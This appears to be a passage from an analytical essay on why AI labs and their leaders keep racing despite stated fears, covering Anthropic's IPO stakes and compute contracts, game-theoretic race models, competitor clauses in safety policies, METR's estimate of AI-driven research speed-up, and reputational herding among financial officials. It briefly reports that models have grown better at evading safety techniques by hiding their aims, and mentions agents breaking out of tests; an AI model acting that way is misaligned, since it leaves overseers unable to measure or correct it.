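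The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. If a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth, Amodei's holding would lose $2.3 billion, of which he would personally bear less than $500 million. The promise therefore considerably weakens the selfish motive to avoid a delay, but not the charitable one. The other $1.9 billion would come out of causes he cares about, and a generous person might find that loss easier than a personal one to use as an excuse for not delaying.

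Anthropic's staff have the same conflict. The company relies on them to object to a dangerous release, but their shares give them a strong reason to hope that it goes ahead. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees' options and other share awards were worth more than $270 billion at the closing price. The article cites estimates that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires and that 600 early ones now have more than $100 million each.

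Computing contracts may matter more than personal wealth. Anthropic trains and runs its models on rented computers, which it must book years before it knows how many customers it will have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity, Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

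*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures from the filing showing that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from July to September and made an operating loss of $567 million. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which would not cover the $70.7 billion due, let alone salaries. The company is in no danger of running out of money soon, because it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Amodei says he plans for the possibility that growth will be much slower than expected. But a company with these contracts has to keep growing, and a year of slower model improvement would reduce its income without reducing what it owes.

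Anthropic's funders can also make their funding depend on growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google may tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Revenue is easy to put in a contract because both sides can measure it, but nobody has an equally good measure of how safe a model is.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

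Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also highlighted Anthropic's admission that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In the example above, such a decline would lower the chance of notice below 20%, while shares and contracts would raise the reward for product work above 3.

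Few companies would print such things, and lying to investors is illegal, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a speech would be. But it does not fully describe the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to everyone else. Securities law calls for this focus on investors because a prospectus exists to protect buyers of shares. Chakravorti would like companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

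Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. According to him, the only step it committed to taking alone was accepting embedded evaluators, and it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also says its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which it told investors it must achieve or lose to its rivals. In September, Amodei had listed recursive self-improvement first of his two reasons for slowing the industry down.

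Amodei asked as a citizen for a limit on what he was selling as chief executive. He could hold both positions without contradiction if he would prefer everyone to slow down but won't do so alone, though role conflict would look the same.

Anthropic's duty to humanity apparently did not put investors off. The shares rose 17% above the offer price on the first day, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a company with such a duty. Investors may trust the company to earn a profit safely, or they may not expect the duty to cost them anything.

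### What a stake can buy

Amodei's defenders can reply that an insider with no stake often has no influence. William White and Claudio Borio had nothing to gain from American mortgages when they warned central bankers in 2003, and few acted on the warning. When Amodei called for pacing, the heads of three rival companies responded within nine hours. He can also hire hundreds of safety researchers. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $82 billion at the first day's closing price, into a public benefit fund, though the fund is not only for AI safety.

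This is a good argument for having some safety-minded people at the top of the industry. But the influence lasts only while the company stays near the front, so its leader always has a reason to save that influence for a more important occasion. If he never risks his position for safety, his reasons for keeping it make little difference to the public.

Money for safety research also helps less if the researchers cannot delay a product. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a decision should challenge it before it is final, and that the company should record the answer. Boeing's representatives would not have qualified for that role, and neither would most of Anthropic's staff if their shares count as pay.

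### Signs of a conflict at work

Holding a stake does not prove that it changed anyone's judgement. The evidence would be stronger if a leader, after acquiring the stake, switched to a view that raised its value, even though no new facts had appeared and equally well-informed people without a stake had not changed their minds.

Altman partly fits this pattern. In May 2023 he told the Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He held no shares directly during that time, so if a conflict changed his position, it probably came from his job running a much larger company. The new government's dislike of regulation might explain the shift just as well.

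Amodei has owned a founder's stake since 2021, yet he made his most forceful call for slowing down in September 2026, two months before the listing, when alarming investors could have cost him billions. Evan Hubinger also publicly estimated the risk of extinction while working at the company as it prepared to sell shares. Both examples count against the simple explanation that the company's insiders stayed silent for financial reasons.

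Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment, arguing that one company's pause would not help if others carried on. By then Anthropic was worth far more than in 2023, as the role-conflict explanation would require, but its rivals had also become stronger.

Outsiders could separate these explanations more easily if labs published a few figures every year, such as the share of computing power used for safety research and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. If safety's share fell as revenue grew, even when a lab was well ahead of its rivals, competition would be a weak explanation for the decline.

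## Competition between firms that all see the danger

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that until then "you've got to get up and dance". He resigned in November as the bank announced $8 billion to $11 billion of write-downs on mortgage investments. Those investments eventually cost Citigroup $30 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*. Democracy Now!'s *Fmr. Citigroup Execs Appear Before Financial Crisis Panel* puts the taxpayer bailout at more than $45 billion, and CNNMoney notes that the government came to own a third of the company.

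Prince was talking about leveraged lending, here the large loans that private equity firms use to buy companies, though people usually quote the remark to explain the mortgage crash. He testified in 2010 that he had asked regulators to curb risky lending, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities* (2010). He also said that Citigroup's bankers would have left if it had refused to take part, according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010). So a bank that refused would have lost that year's fees and the bankers it needed to earn fees the next year.

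Competition kept Citigroup making leveraged loans that its chief executive, Prince, had doubts about. It explains less well the bank's main loss, $30 billion on the safest-looking slices of CDOs. When the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed Prince in March 2010, he recalled spending the summer of 2007 on the leveraged loans and hearing only in mid-September that the CDOs might be a problem. Colleagues had assured him that house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide before Citigroup was in trouble. He had strong reason to claim ignorance, but the mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 seem to have been just as confident.

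### A race between two labs

Suppose two AI labs compete for a market worth 100. At equal speed they get 50 each. If one races and the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the slower lab 20. A catastrophe costs each lab L, measured on the same scale, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 25% if both do. A lab's payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of catastrophe times L. With L = 100, the payoffs are:

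| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 50 − 5 = 45 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Lab races | 80 − 15 = 65 | 50 − 25 = 25 |

Racing earns a lab 20 more whatever its rival does, so both labs race and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs already know every number in the table, so another warning would not change what they do.

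Racing adds 30 to a lab's market share, but it also raises the risk by ten percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.10 × L. When L is above 300, that loss exceeds the gain, and each lab does better by going slowly even if its rival races.

The size of L depends on whose losses count. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a government rescue like Citigroup's may spare them some of that, so for them L might be 100 or less. A chief executive who counts his family's lives, or everyone's, should put it far above 300. If this game described the real race, leaders who sincerely feared extinction would slow down alone, without any law or treaty. They have not, so either they are less afraid than they say or they believe the real race differs from this game.

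### When the fastest lab sets the risk

Suppose instead that the danger depends only on the fastest lab. The chance of catastrophe is 25% if either lab races and 5% if both go slowly. A lab that holds back while its rival races loses 30 in market share without reducing the risk. If its rival is racing, a lab is therefore 30 better off racing too, however large the loss L from a catastrophe, even if that catastrophe is the end of the world.

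If its rival goes slowly, a lab still gains 30 by racing but raises the risk by 20 percentage points, so racing leaves it worse off once L exceeds 150. With L = 200, a lab gets 40 if both go slowly and only 30 if it alone races. When L is above 150, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both labs race and one in which neither does, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

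A lab should go slowly if the chance that its rival will too is higher than 150 ÷ L, which is 75% for L = 200, 50% for L = 300 and 10% for L = 1,500. Greater fear still favors caution, because a more frightened lab can go slowly with less trust in its rival. Going slowly is harder to justify with more rivals. If a lab with L = 300 faces four rivals, and racing still gains it 30, each rival must be about 84% likely to go slowly before the lab should do so itself (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), assuming the rivals decide independently.

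Lab leaders and their critics disagree largely about whether one lab's restraint lowers the total risk. Critics who think it does will see a chief executive who fears the danger but races anyway as a hypocrite or a fool, while his defenders will see him as trapped. Whether restraint helps probably depends on the danger. When a lab's agents break out of its own tests, that lab can remove the risk by itself. But if one careless lab's model will help anyone make a pathogen, the other labs' refusals do little good.

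Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. He lists five conditions under which sensible individual choices harm everyone, and argues that AI development meets them all. One condition is that each firm does better by racing, whatever the others do, which is false in the second game when L is above 150. He also notes that repeated interaction can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient and can see what the others are doing. Embedded evaluators could provide that visibility if they let each lab know whether its rivals had really slowed down.

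People who want to cooperate may still fail to if they do not know how close the danger is. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avert a disaster. When players did not know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI labs face at least as much uncertainty, since nobody knows what level of capability would be too dangerous.

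### What a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a fuller version of the second game. Several teams differ in skill, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The first to finish wins, and only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning safely. It ranges from 0, where the team likes that outcome as much as its own safe victory, to 1, where the team considers it as bad as a disaster.

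When the teams know one another's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1 for complete safety. (A team can make up for 0.1 of missing skill by giving up 0.1 of safety.) With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the highest possible, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. Enmity lowers safety because a runner-up that hates losing will cut more corners to win, so the leader must take more risk to stay ahead.

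Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. This complicates the case for openness between labs. A lab has a reason to hurry if it learns that a competitor is close behind, though it can slow down without falling behind if it learns that the competitor has slowed down.

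Scott Alexander hopes that labs that care about safety will lead and use their lead to do alignment research. In the model, a lead improves safety, but only slightly if the lead is small and the rival is hostile.

### If a worse actor would build it anyway

Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In June 2025, he said he had been dragging his feet on building it until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

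*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to a researcher at OpenAI. If she turns the job down, OpenAI will probably build the dangerous system anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would build it. By refusing, she gives up a six- or seven-figure salary and changes almost nothing. The essay gives this reasoning less weight than optimism and getting used to extreme risks in explaining why people build AI.

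The first part of the argument is largely true for individual companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on an index that combines many tests of AI models. On 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. If any one of these companies had shut down that day, the best model available to the public would have been about as good as before.

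But even a very small reduction in risk can justify restraint for someone who believes the stakes are this high. In the games above, if a lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, going slowly is the better choice once L exceeds 300. The threshold is 3,000 if restraint lowers the chance by one point, and 30,000 for a tenth of a point. Lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a point would save about eight million lives on average. So a leader who counts those lives can justify putting market share first only if he believes that his restraint would lower the risk by much less than that, or would make matters worse.

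Alexander's case is of the second kind, because he expects a careful lab in front to be safer than a careless one. Whether he is right depends on how the other labs respond. Suppose a careful lab at the front lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds six percentage points. The chance is then 26%, slightly higher than if the lab had stayed out. Nobody has measured either effect, but the history of the labs suggests the second is real. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over similar worries, and Musk then started xAI. Each newcomer had a reason to think it would do better than the existing labs, but each also added a competitor to the race.

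Defenders can answer that a lab must be near the front to influence its rivals, but that influence would not reduce the risk much unless the rivals changed their behaviour.

The replaceability argument also fails for the labs as a group. Each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can say that the other two would carry on without it. All three may be right, yet together they could stop. The argument is therefore a better excuse for racing if a lab is also working hard for rules that would bind everyone, as Prince said he had.

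### The argument about China

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a lab in China. If the American companies slowed down and the Chinese ones did not, a dictatorship might get the most powerful technology first and use it to dominate other countries. This is a better argument for not slowing down than competition among American companies, because no single government can end the international race.

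*Making Sense of the Death Race* objects that AI researchers did not give this reason when OpenAI began. It adds that people who thought both outcomes were horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. This second objection still applies to anyone who mentions China only to explain why nothing can be done, but no longer to Dario Amodei, whose pacing plan ends with agreements with authoritarian governments.

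A more basic reply is that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it does not matter which country builds it. This settles the question only for someone who thinks loss of control is nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance at 20% still has reason to care who builds it, because the builder's politics matter a great deal in the other 80% of cases.

The size of America's lead matters more than either side usually admits. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) does about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so this gap is a rough measure of the American lead. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept their pace, China would catch up in about six and a half months. Catching up would take 13 months if American labs worked at half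 speed, and 26 months if they worked at three-quarters speed.

However, the extra time is the same in every case. In 26 months at three-quarters speed, American labs would make 19.5 months of ordinary progress, so they would gain 6.5 months for safety work, the same as they would gain from stopping completely. Without being overtaken, American labs can gain only as much extra time as their initial lead. Chinese labs might slow down too if they depend on copying American models, which would extend the lead, or they might have better models that they have not released. But on these figures, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would require China's cooperation.

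Fear of China can also make the race worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, enmity is 1 when a team believes a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and the leader is least careful at that level. If both governments believe this about each other, each has a reason to cut corners and can point to the other's haste as proof that it was right.

### Clauses about competitors

The frontier labs have built the logic of the second game into their safety policies. These policies list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have once it acquires them. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy lets it lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Anthropic argued in its 2024 policy that the extra risk it added would then be small. It said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act if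 it took this step.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that its precautions would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally.

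These clauses are reasonable when the danger depends on the least careful lab, but much harder to defend for accidents that a lab could prevent by itself. Each lab also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, when it would profit from deciding that they are not. If several labs have such clauses, one lab relaxing its safeguards can allow the next to do the same.

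Mengesha calls Anthropic's clause a relaxation of commitments, though he likes that it is public and conditional. He proposes a public registry in which labs would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, and might forfeit a bond if they broke their word. In the first game with L = 100, a lab gains 20 by racing, so a bond of more than 20 would make going slowly the better choice. Labs would have little reason to offer such a bond unless a government required one or their rivals offered one too.

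### The pace after September 2026

On 30 September 2026, less than three weeks after Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's pacing plan, Google announced a new frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 at about the same time, judging by a reference in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Neither company broke a promise with these releases, because the plan's limits on speed depended on an agreement that the labs had not made and that antitrust law might forbid. The labs had also probably done most of the training before Amodei published his essay.

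How fast models improve is better evidence than release dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated that rate inside Anthropic from August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

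*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's call, because only about seven weeks of the period METR studied came after it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so there was little sign that the problem would solve itself.

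Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under 2, and it called exceeding that figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but less alarming than the number would have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

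Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and if so the secrecy reduces the danger. It also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The result would have been more useful than benchmark scores for judging whether the company was putting safety first.

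Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's claim that AI caused about 80% of the company's speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46, which rises to 2 if the company also doubles its research computing power. He estimates that AI's own share of the speed-up is below 50%. If he is right, limiting computing power for experiments would slow a lab considerably, and inspectors could probably measure that computing power more easily than how much AI helps the lab's researchers.

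Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It acknowledged that AI was automating some of the work but said that humans remained involved. Yet by late November, Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, was describing models that help to improve themselves and calling leadership in AI the company's top priority (Morris, 2026, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves*, a Financial Times interview reprinted in Arabic). Things may have changed in those weeks, but Google also had reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and ambitious in a newspaper.

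If METR and Google were both right in October, Anthropic should have been pulling away, but Mantell and Stewart found that Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. They compared public models, whereas METR also had data on unreleased Anthropic models, so Anthropic may have had a larger lead than its competitors could see. If so, it had some room to slow down without falling behind Google.

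## Reputation and the price of a false alarm

A central banker has no competitors to take her customers, but she may still keep quiet about a danger because a warning could damage her reputation. John Maynard Keynes described the same problem among professional investors in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he concluded that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". An investor who looks many years ahead must often go against average opinion, so the committees and boards that judge him think he is rash. If he succeeds, they become more convinced of it, and if he does badly at first, they show him little mercy.

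### Why it looks bad to be alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, turned this idea into a model in which a manager sensibly copies another manager and ignores good information of his own. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out its steps, which apply equally well to two officials deciding whether to warn of a crisis:

1. Each official is either able or not, and nobody knows which, including the officials themselves.
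2. Each privately sees a sign of danger or of safety. An able official's sign is right more often than not, while the other kind of official sees only noise.
3. Two able officials see the same sign, because they are looking at the same piece of the truth. When they are wrong, they are wrong together.
4. One official follows her sign and either warns or stays silent. Her colleague sees what she did and then chooses.
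5. Everyone learns whether the crisis came, and judges both officials by their choices and the outcome.

If the two officials disagree, they cannot both be able. Disagreement therefore counts against each of them, whoever turns out to be right.

Suppose that half of all officials are able, that able ones are right 60% of the time, and that a crisis is as likely as not. If observers take each choice as an honest report of what the official saw, they will put the chance that the colleague is able at:

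| | He was right | He was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agreed with her | 62% | 57% |
| He disagreed with her | 40% | 27% |

With these numbers Keynes's remark is literally true, since the colleague has a better reputation after a shared failure (57%) than after succeeding alone (40%). Even able officials are often wrong in this example, so a single result is weak evidence of ability, weaker than disagreement. If able officials were right 80% of the time, succeeding alone would be slightly better for the colleague's reputation than a shared failure (53% against 46%).

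Now suppose she stays silent and he sees a sign of danger. The two signs cancel out, so he thinks a crisis is still as likely as not. If he warns, his reputation will be 33% on average. If he stays silent, observers will realise that he would have done so whatever he saw, and his reputation will remain at 50%. So he stays silent, and nobody learns that he saw a sign of danger.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that officials would herd like this only if able people's errors resembled one another. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this conclusion depended on a special assumption about how likely each outcome was beforehand. Without it, people herd even when their errors are unrelated. In the simplest version of their analysis, someone who cares only about looking able will warn only if the evidence makes a crisis more likely than not. Such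 an official would not warn of a 20% chance of a crash, even though there would be excellent reasons to tell the public.

The model simplifies by assuming that officials have no conscience and can only say yes or no, and that the people judging them calculate perfectly. Real officials can hedge. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who studies bubbles, sat on an advisory panel of the New York Fed until 2004. He believed that bubbles were forming in shares and housing, but he warned the panel only "very gently" because he felt he might lose his place if he strayed too far from the consensus. Shiller (2008), in *Challenging the Crowd in Whispers, Not Shouts*, adds that many mainstream economists admitted in casual conversation that excitement was driving prices, though very few would discuss it professionally.

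Shiller wrote this after the crash, so hindsight could have made him remember his doubts as clearer than they were. But his 2005 book had already said that falling markets could lead to bankruptcies among financial institutions and perhaps a worldwide recession. He remembers fearing that critics would call him an alarmist, and some did. Hedging a warning reduces the embarrassment of a false alarm but makes the warning easier to ignore, even if it is correct.

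### When a warning pays

The official's choice comes down to a simple inequality. Let p be the chance of a crisis, c what a false alarm costs her, and b the blame she faces if she stays silent and the crisis comes. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and silence has an expected cost of p × b. Warning pays only when

b/c > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 10%, the blame must exceed nine times the penalty for a false alarm. At 25% it must exceed three times that penalty, and at 50% the two need only be equal. The public would use the same formula to compare the damage from a crisis with the cost of precautions. If a crash does a hundred times as much damage as a precaution costs, and the precaution works, the public should want a warning whenever the probability of a crash is above about 1%.

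Each official also takes less blame when everyone was silent. Suppose being the only one to miss a crisis would hurt an official 20 times as much as raising a false alarm. She should warn whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 5%. If ten officials miss it and split the same blame equally, each is hurt only twice as much as by a false alarm, so each should wait until the chance is above 33%. If the chance is 20%, all ten may keep quiet because the others are doing so, although any of them would speak if she expected to take the blame alone.

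The inequality leaves out the reward for a correct warning, which can greatly advance a career. Including that reward has the same effect as raising b. The inequality also treats each warning separately, although a third false alarm will probably harm an official more than either of the first two did.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at a Jackson Hole conference honouring Alan Greenspan's years at the Fed. He had planned to describe the benefits of financial growth, but became worried while writing the speech. In Walker's interview *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, he recalls telling his wife as he left home that it would "either make or break me".

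Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that the way investment managers were paid and judged encouraged them to take "tail" risks, which rarely go wrong but do severe damage when they do. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s earned largely fixed salaries and had little reason to gamble. By 2005, investment managers earned much more after a good year and only somewhat less after a bad one, and investors compared them with their competitors.

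Suppose a manager guarantees $100 million of debt for a fee of $1 million a year, with a 2% chance each year that he must pay in full. The guarantee loses $1 million a year on average. Yet he has a 90% chance of getting through five years without paying out, and during that time he seems to be earning money at no risk.

Rajan thought that managers also copied one another, because a manager with the same holdings as his peers cannot do much worse than them. The two habits reinforced each other in a boom, when managers took the same hidden risk and were reassured that others were taking it too. He saw a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown", and doubted that banks could supply cash to the markets if one happened. As a mild remedy, he suggested requiring top managers to keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

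In a serious reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), the Fed governor Donald Kohn pointed out that individual investors could take more risk without making the whole system more dangerous, and that the large losses of 2001 to 2003 had not stopped lenders from lending. He thought companies would easily get around rules on pay, as they had when a 1993 change in tax law pushed them towards stock options. He also expected the managers' employers to restrain them, since these firms planned to stay in the market for the long term and would not want to endanger their reputations. Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary, was ruder, and attacked the "basic, slightly Luddite premise" of Rajan's paper.

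Kohn assumed that a big loss would damage a manager's reputation. Rajan had argued in his talk that a manager who follows the herd into disaster can blame the collective crash and find a job at another fund. The years before 2008 support Rajan, although following the herd did not protect everyone. Charles Prince lost his job at Citigroup despite having taken the same risks as his competitors.

Rajan's later career shows that people who warn of a crisis are not always ruined. He testified to the Senate in 2009 and advised India's prime minister, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), and he governed India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. Shiller won a Nobel Prize in 2013. But both men turned out to be right, and both had distinguished academic careers to fall back on. Nobody knows how Rajan's colleagues would have treated him if the markets had stayed calm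 for another ten years, though he expected to "look really stupid". He had limited that danger by giving no date and calling the chance of a crisis small, a claim that ten calm years could not have disproved.

Bank employees who warned about risk may have suffered more for it than a famous economist like Rajan did. Shortly before the crisis, Rajan asked a risk officer from a European bank why nobody at a meeting of risk managers was discussing risk. The man replied that anyone who had talked about it was "no longer here". Rajan recalled this single remark years later, so it cannot show how often banks removed such people.

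Rajan is fairly forgiving of the people who ignored him. As a regulator, he learned that many people are always predicting disaster, and that the warning letter everyone remembers after a bank fails was one of 150 like it. He told Walker that one of the alarmists is almost always right, "but there are 15 of them".

### Runs and missing proof

A central banker has a better reason than embarrassment to stay silent, because her warning can cause the crisis it predicts. Banks lend for years at a time but let depositors withdraw at any moment. The Minneapolis Fed interview explains that depositors run as soon as they become frightened, and that a run can bring down an otherwise healthy bank. If she announces that a bank may fail, its customers have good reason to withdraw their money immediately, and their withdrawals may make it fail.

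Suppose a crisis would do damage of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening if a bank insider stays silent, so the expected damage is 10. A public warning raises the chance to 30% but gives other banks time to prepare. The warning is worth making only if their preparations reduce the damage to less than a third of 100.

The fear of starting a bank run is a good excuse for silence in the last weeks before a crisis, when a supervisor can still press the bank in private, but not years earlier. William White and Claudio Borio warned about credit booms in 2003, and Rajan warned about pay in 2005. No depositors ran, because neither warning gave them a reason to leave a particular bank.

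Worry about public confidence may still discourage early warnings. In 2005 Shiller found a Fed research paper that mentioned a possible housing bubble, and called the economist who wrote it to ask why he hadn't said so more strongly. The economist "hemmed and hawed", Shiller recalls in PBS NewsHour's *Why the Fed Can't Say There's a Housing Bubble* (2013). Shiller guessed that the economist was keeping his doubts to himself because people would attribute them to his superiors, whose job includes managing the public's confidence. The economist did not give this reason, and he may have been unsure.

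Another difficulty is that when officials act on a warning in time, the crisis they prevent leaves no proof. Suppose they act on 100 warnings, each about a danger with a 10% chance of happening, and prevent 80% of the crises that would have come. Ninety of the warnings would be false alarms, eight would lead officials to prevent a crisis, and two would be followed by a crisis anyway. The public would see 98 quiet outcomes and be unable to tell the eight successes from the 90 false alarms.

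An effective official therefore suffers the penalty for a false alarm even in some cases where she was right. This changes little for rare dangers. At p = 10%, the blame for silence must exceed 9.8 times the penalty for a false alarm, up from nine times. At p = 50%, the required ratio rises from 1 to 1.8, so the lack of proof discourages warnings most when the danger is likely and the remedy works.

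### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI ran into these problems in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The full model had about 1.56 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI first released a version with 124 million. It then released larger versions in stages, reaching about half the full size by August. OpenAI (2019) planned to release the full model within months unless its research partners found problems or somebody misused the version already out.

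Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported within days that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI must be withholding it just to get into the news. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out this theory in more detail. Journalists would cover a dangerous model more than an ordinary one, and the coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. OpenAI had also given journalists access to the model, which fits the theory, but a company that sincerely wanted to start a public debate would do the same.

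People who worked on AI policy reacted largely positively, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were glad that somebody had begun to develop norms for publishing potentially harmful research, even if this model was not especially risky. Machine-learning researchers objected that secrecy made the work harder to check and repeat. The effect of a false alarm on reputation therefore depended on the audience. OpenAI lost some respect among researchers, who prized openness, but gained some among the people who might one day write the rules.

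OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, and no catastrophe followed. Its original fears were probably too strong, because the delay cannot explain why little went wrong after it ended. But the delay was useful. MIT Technology Review describes a study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University in which readers took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. Other researchers used the time to work on detecting machine-written text.

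OpenAI also lost no customers by holding back GPT-2 for nine months, because it did not yet sell access to its models. A lab that did the same with its best model now would risk a large part of its income, and few people would accuse it of doing so for publicity.

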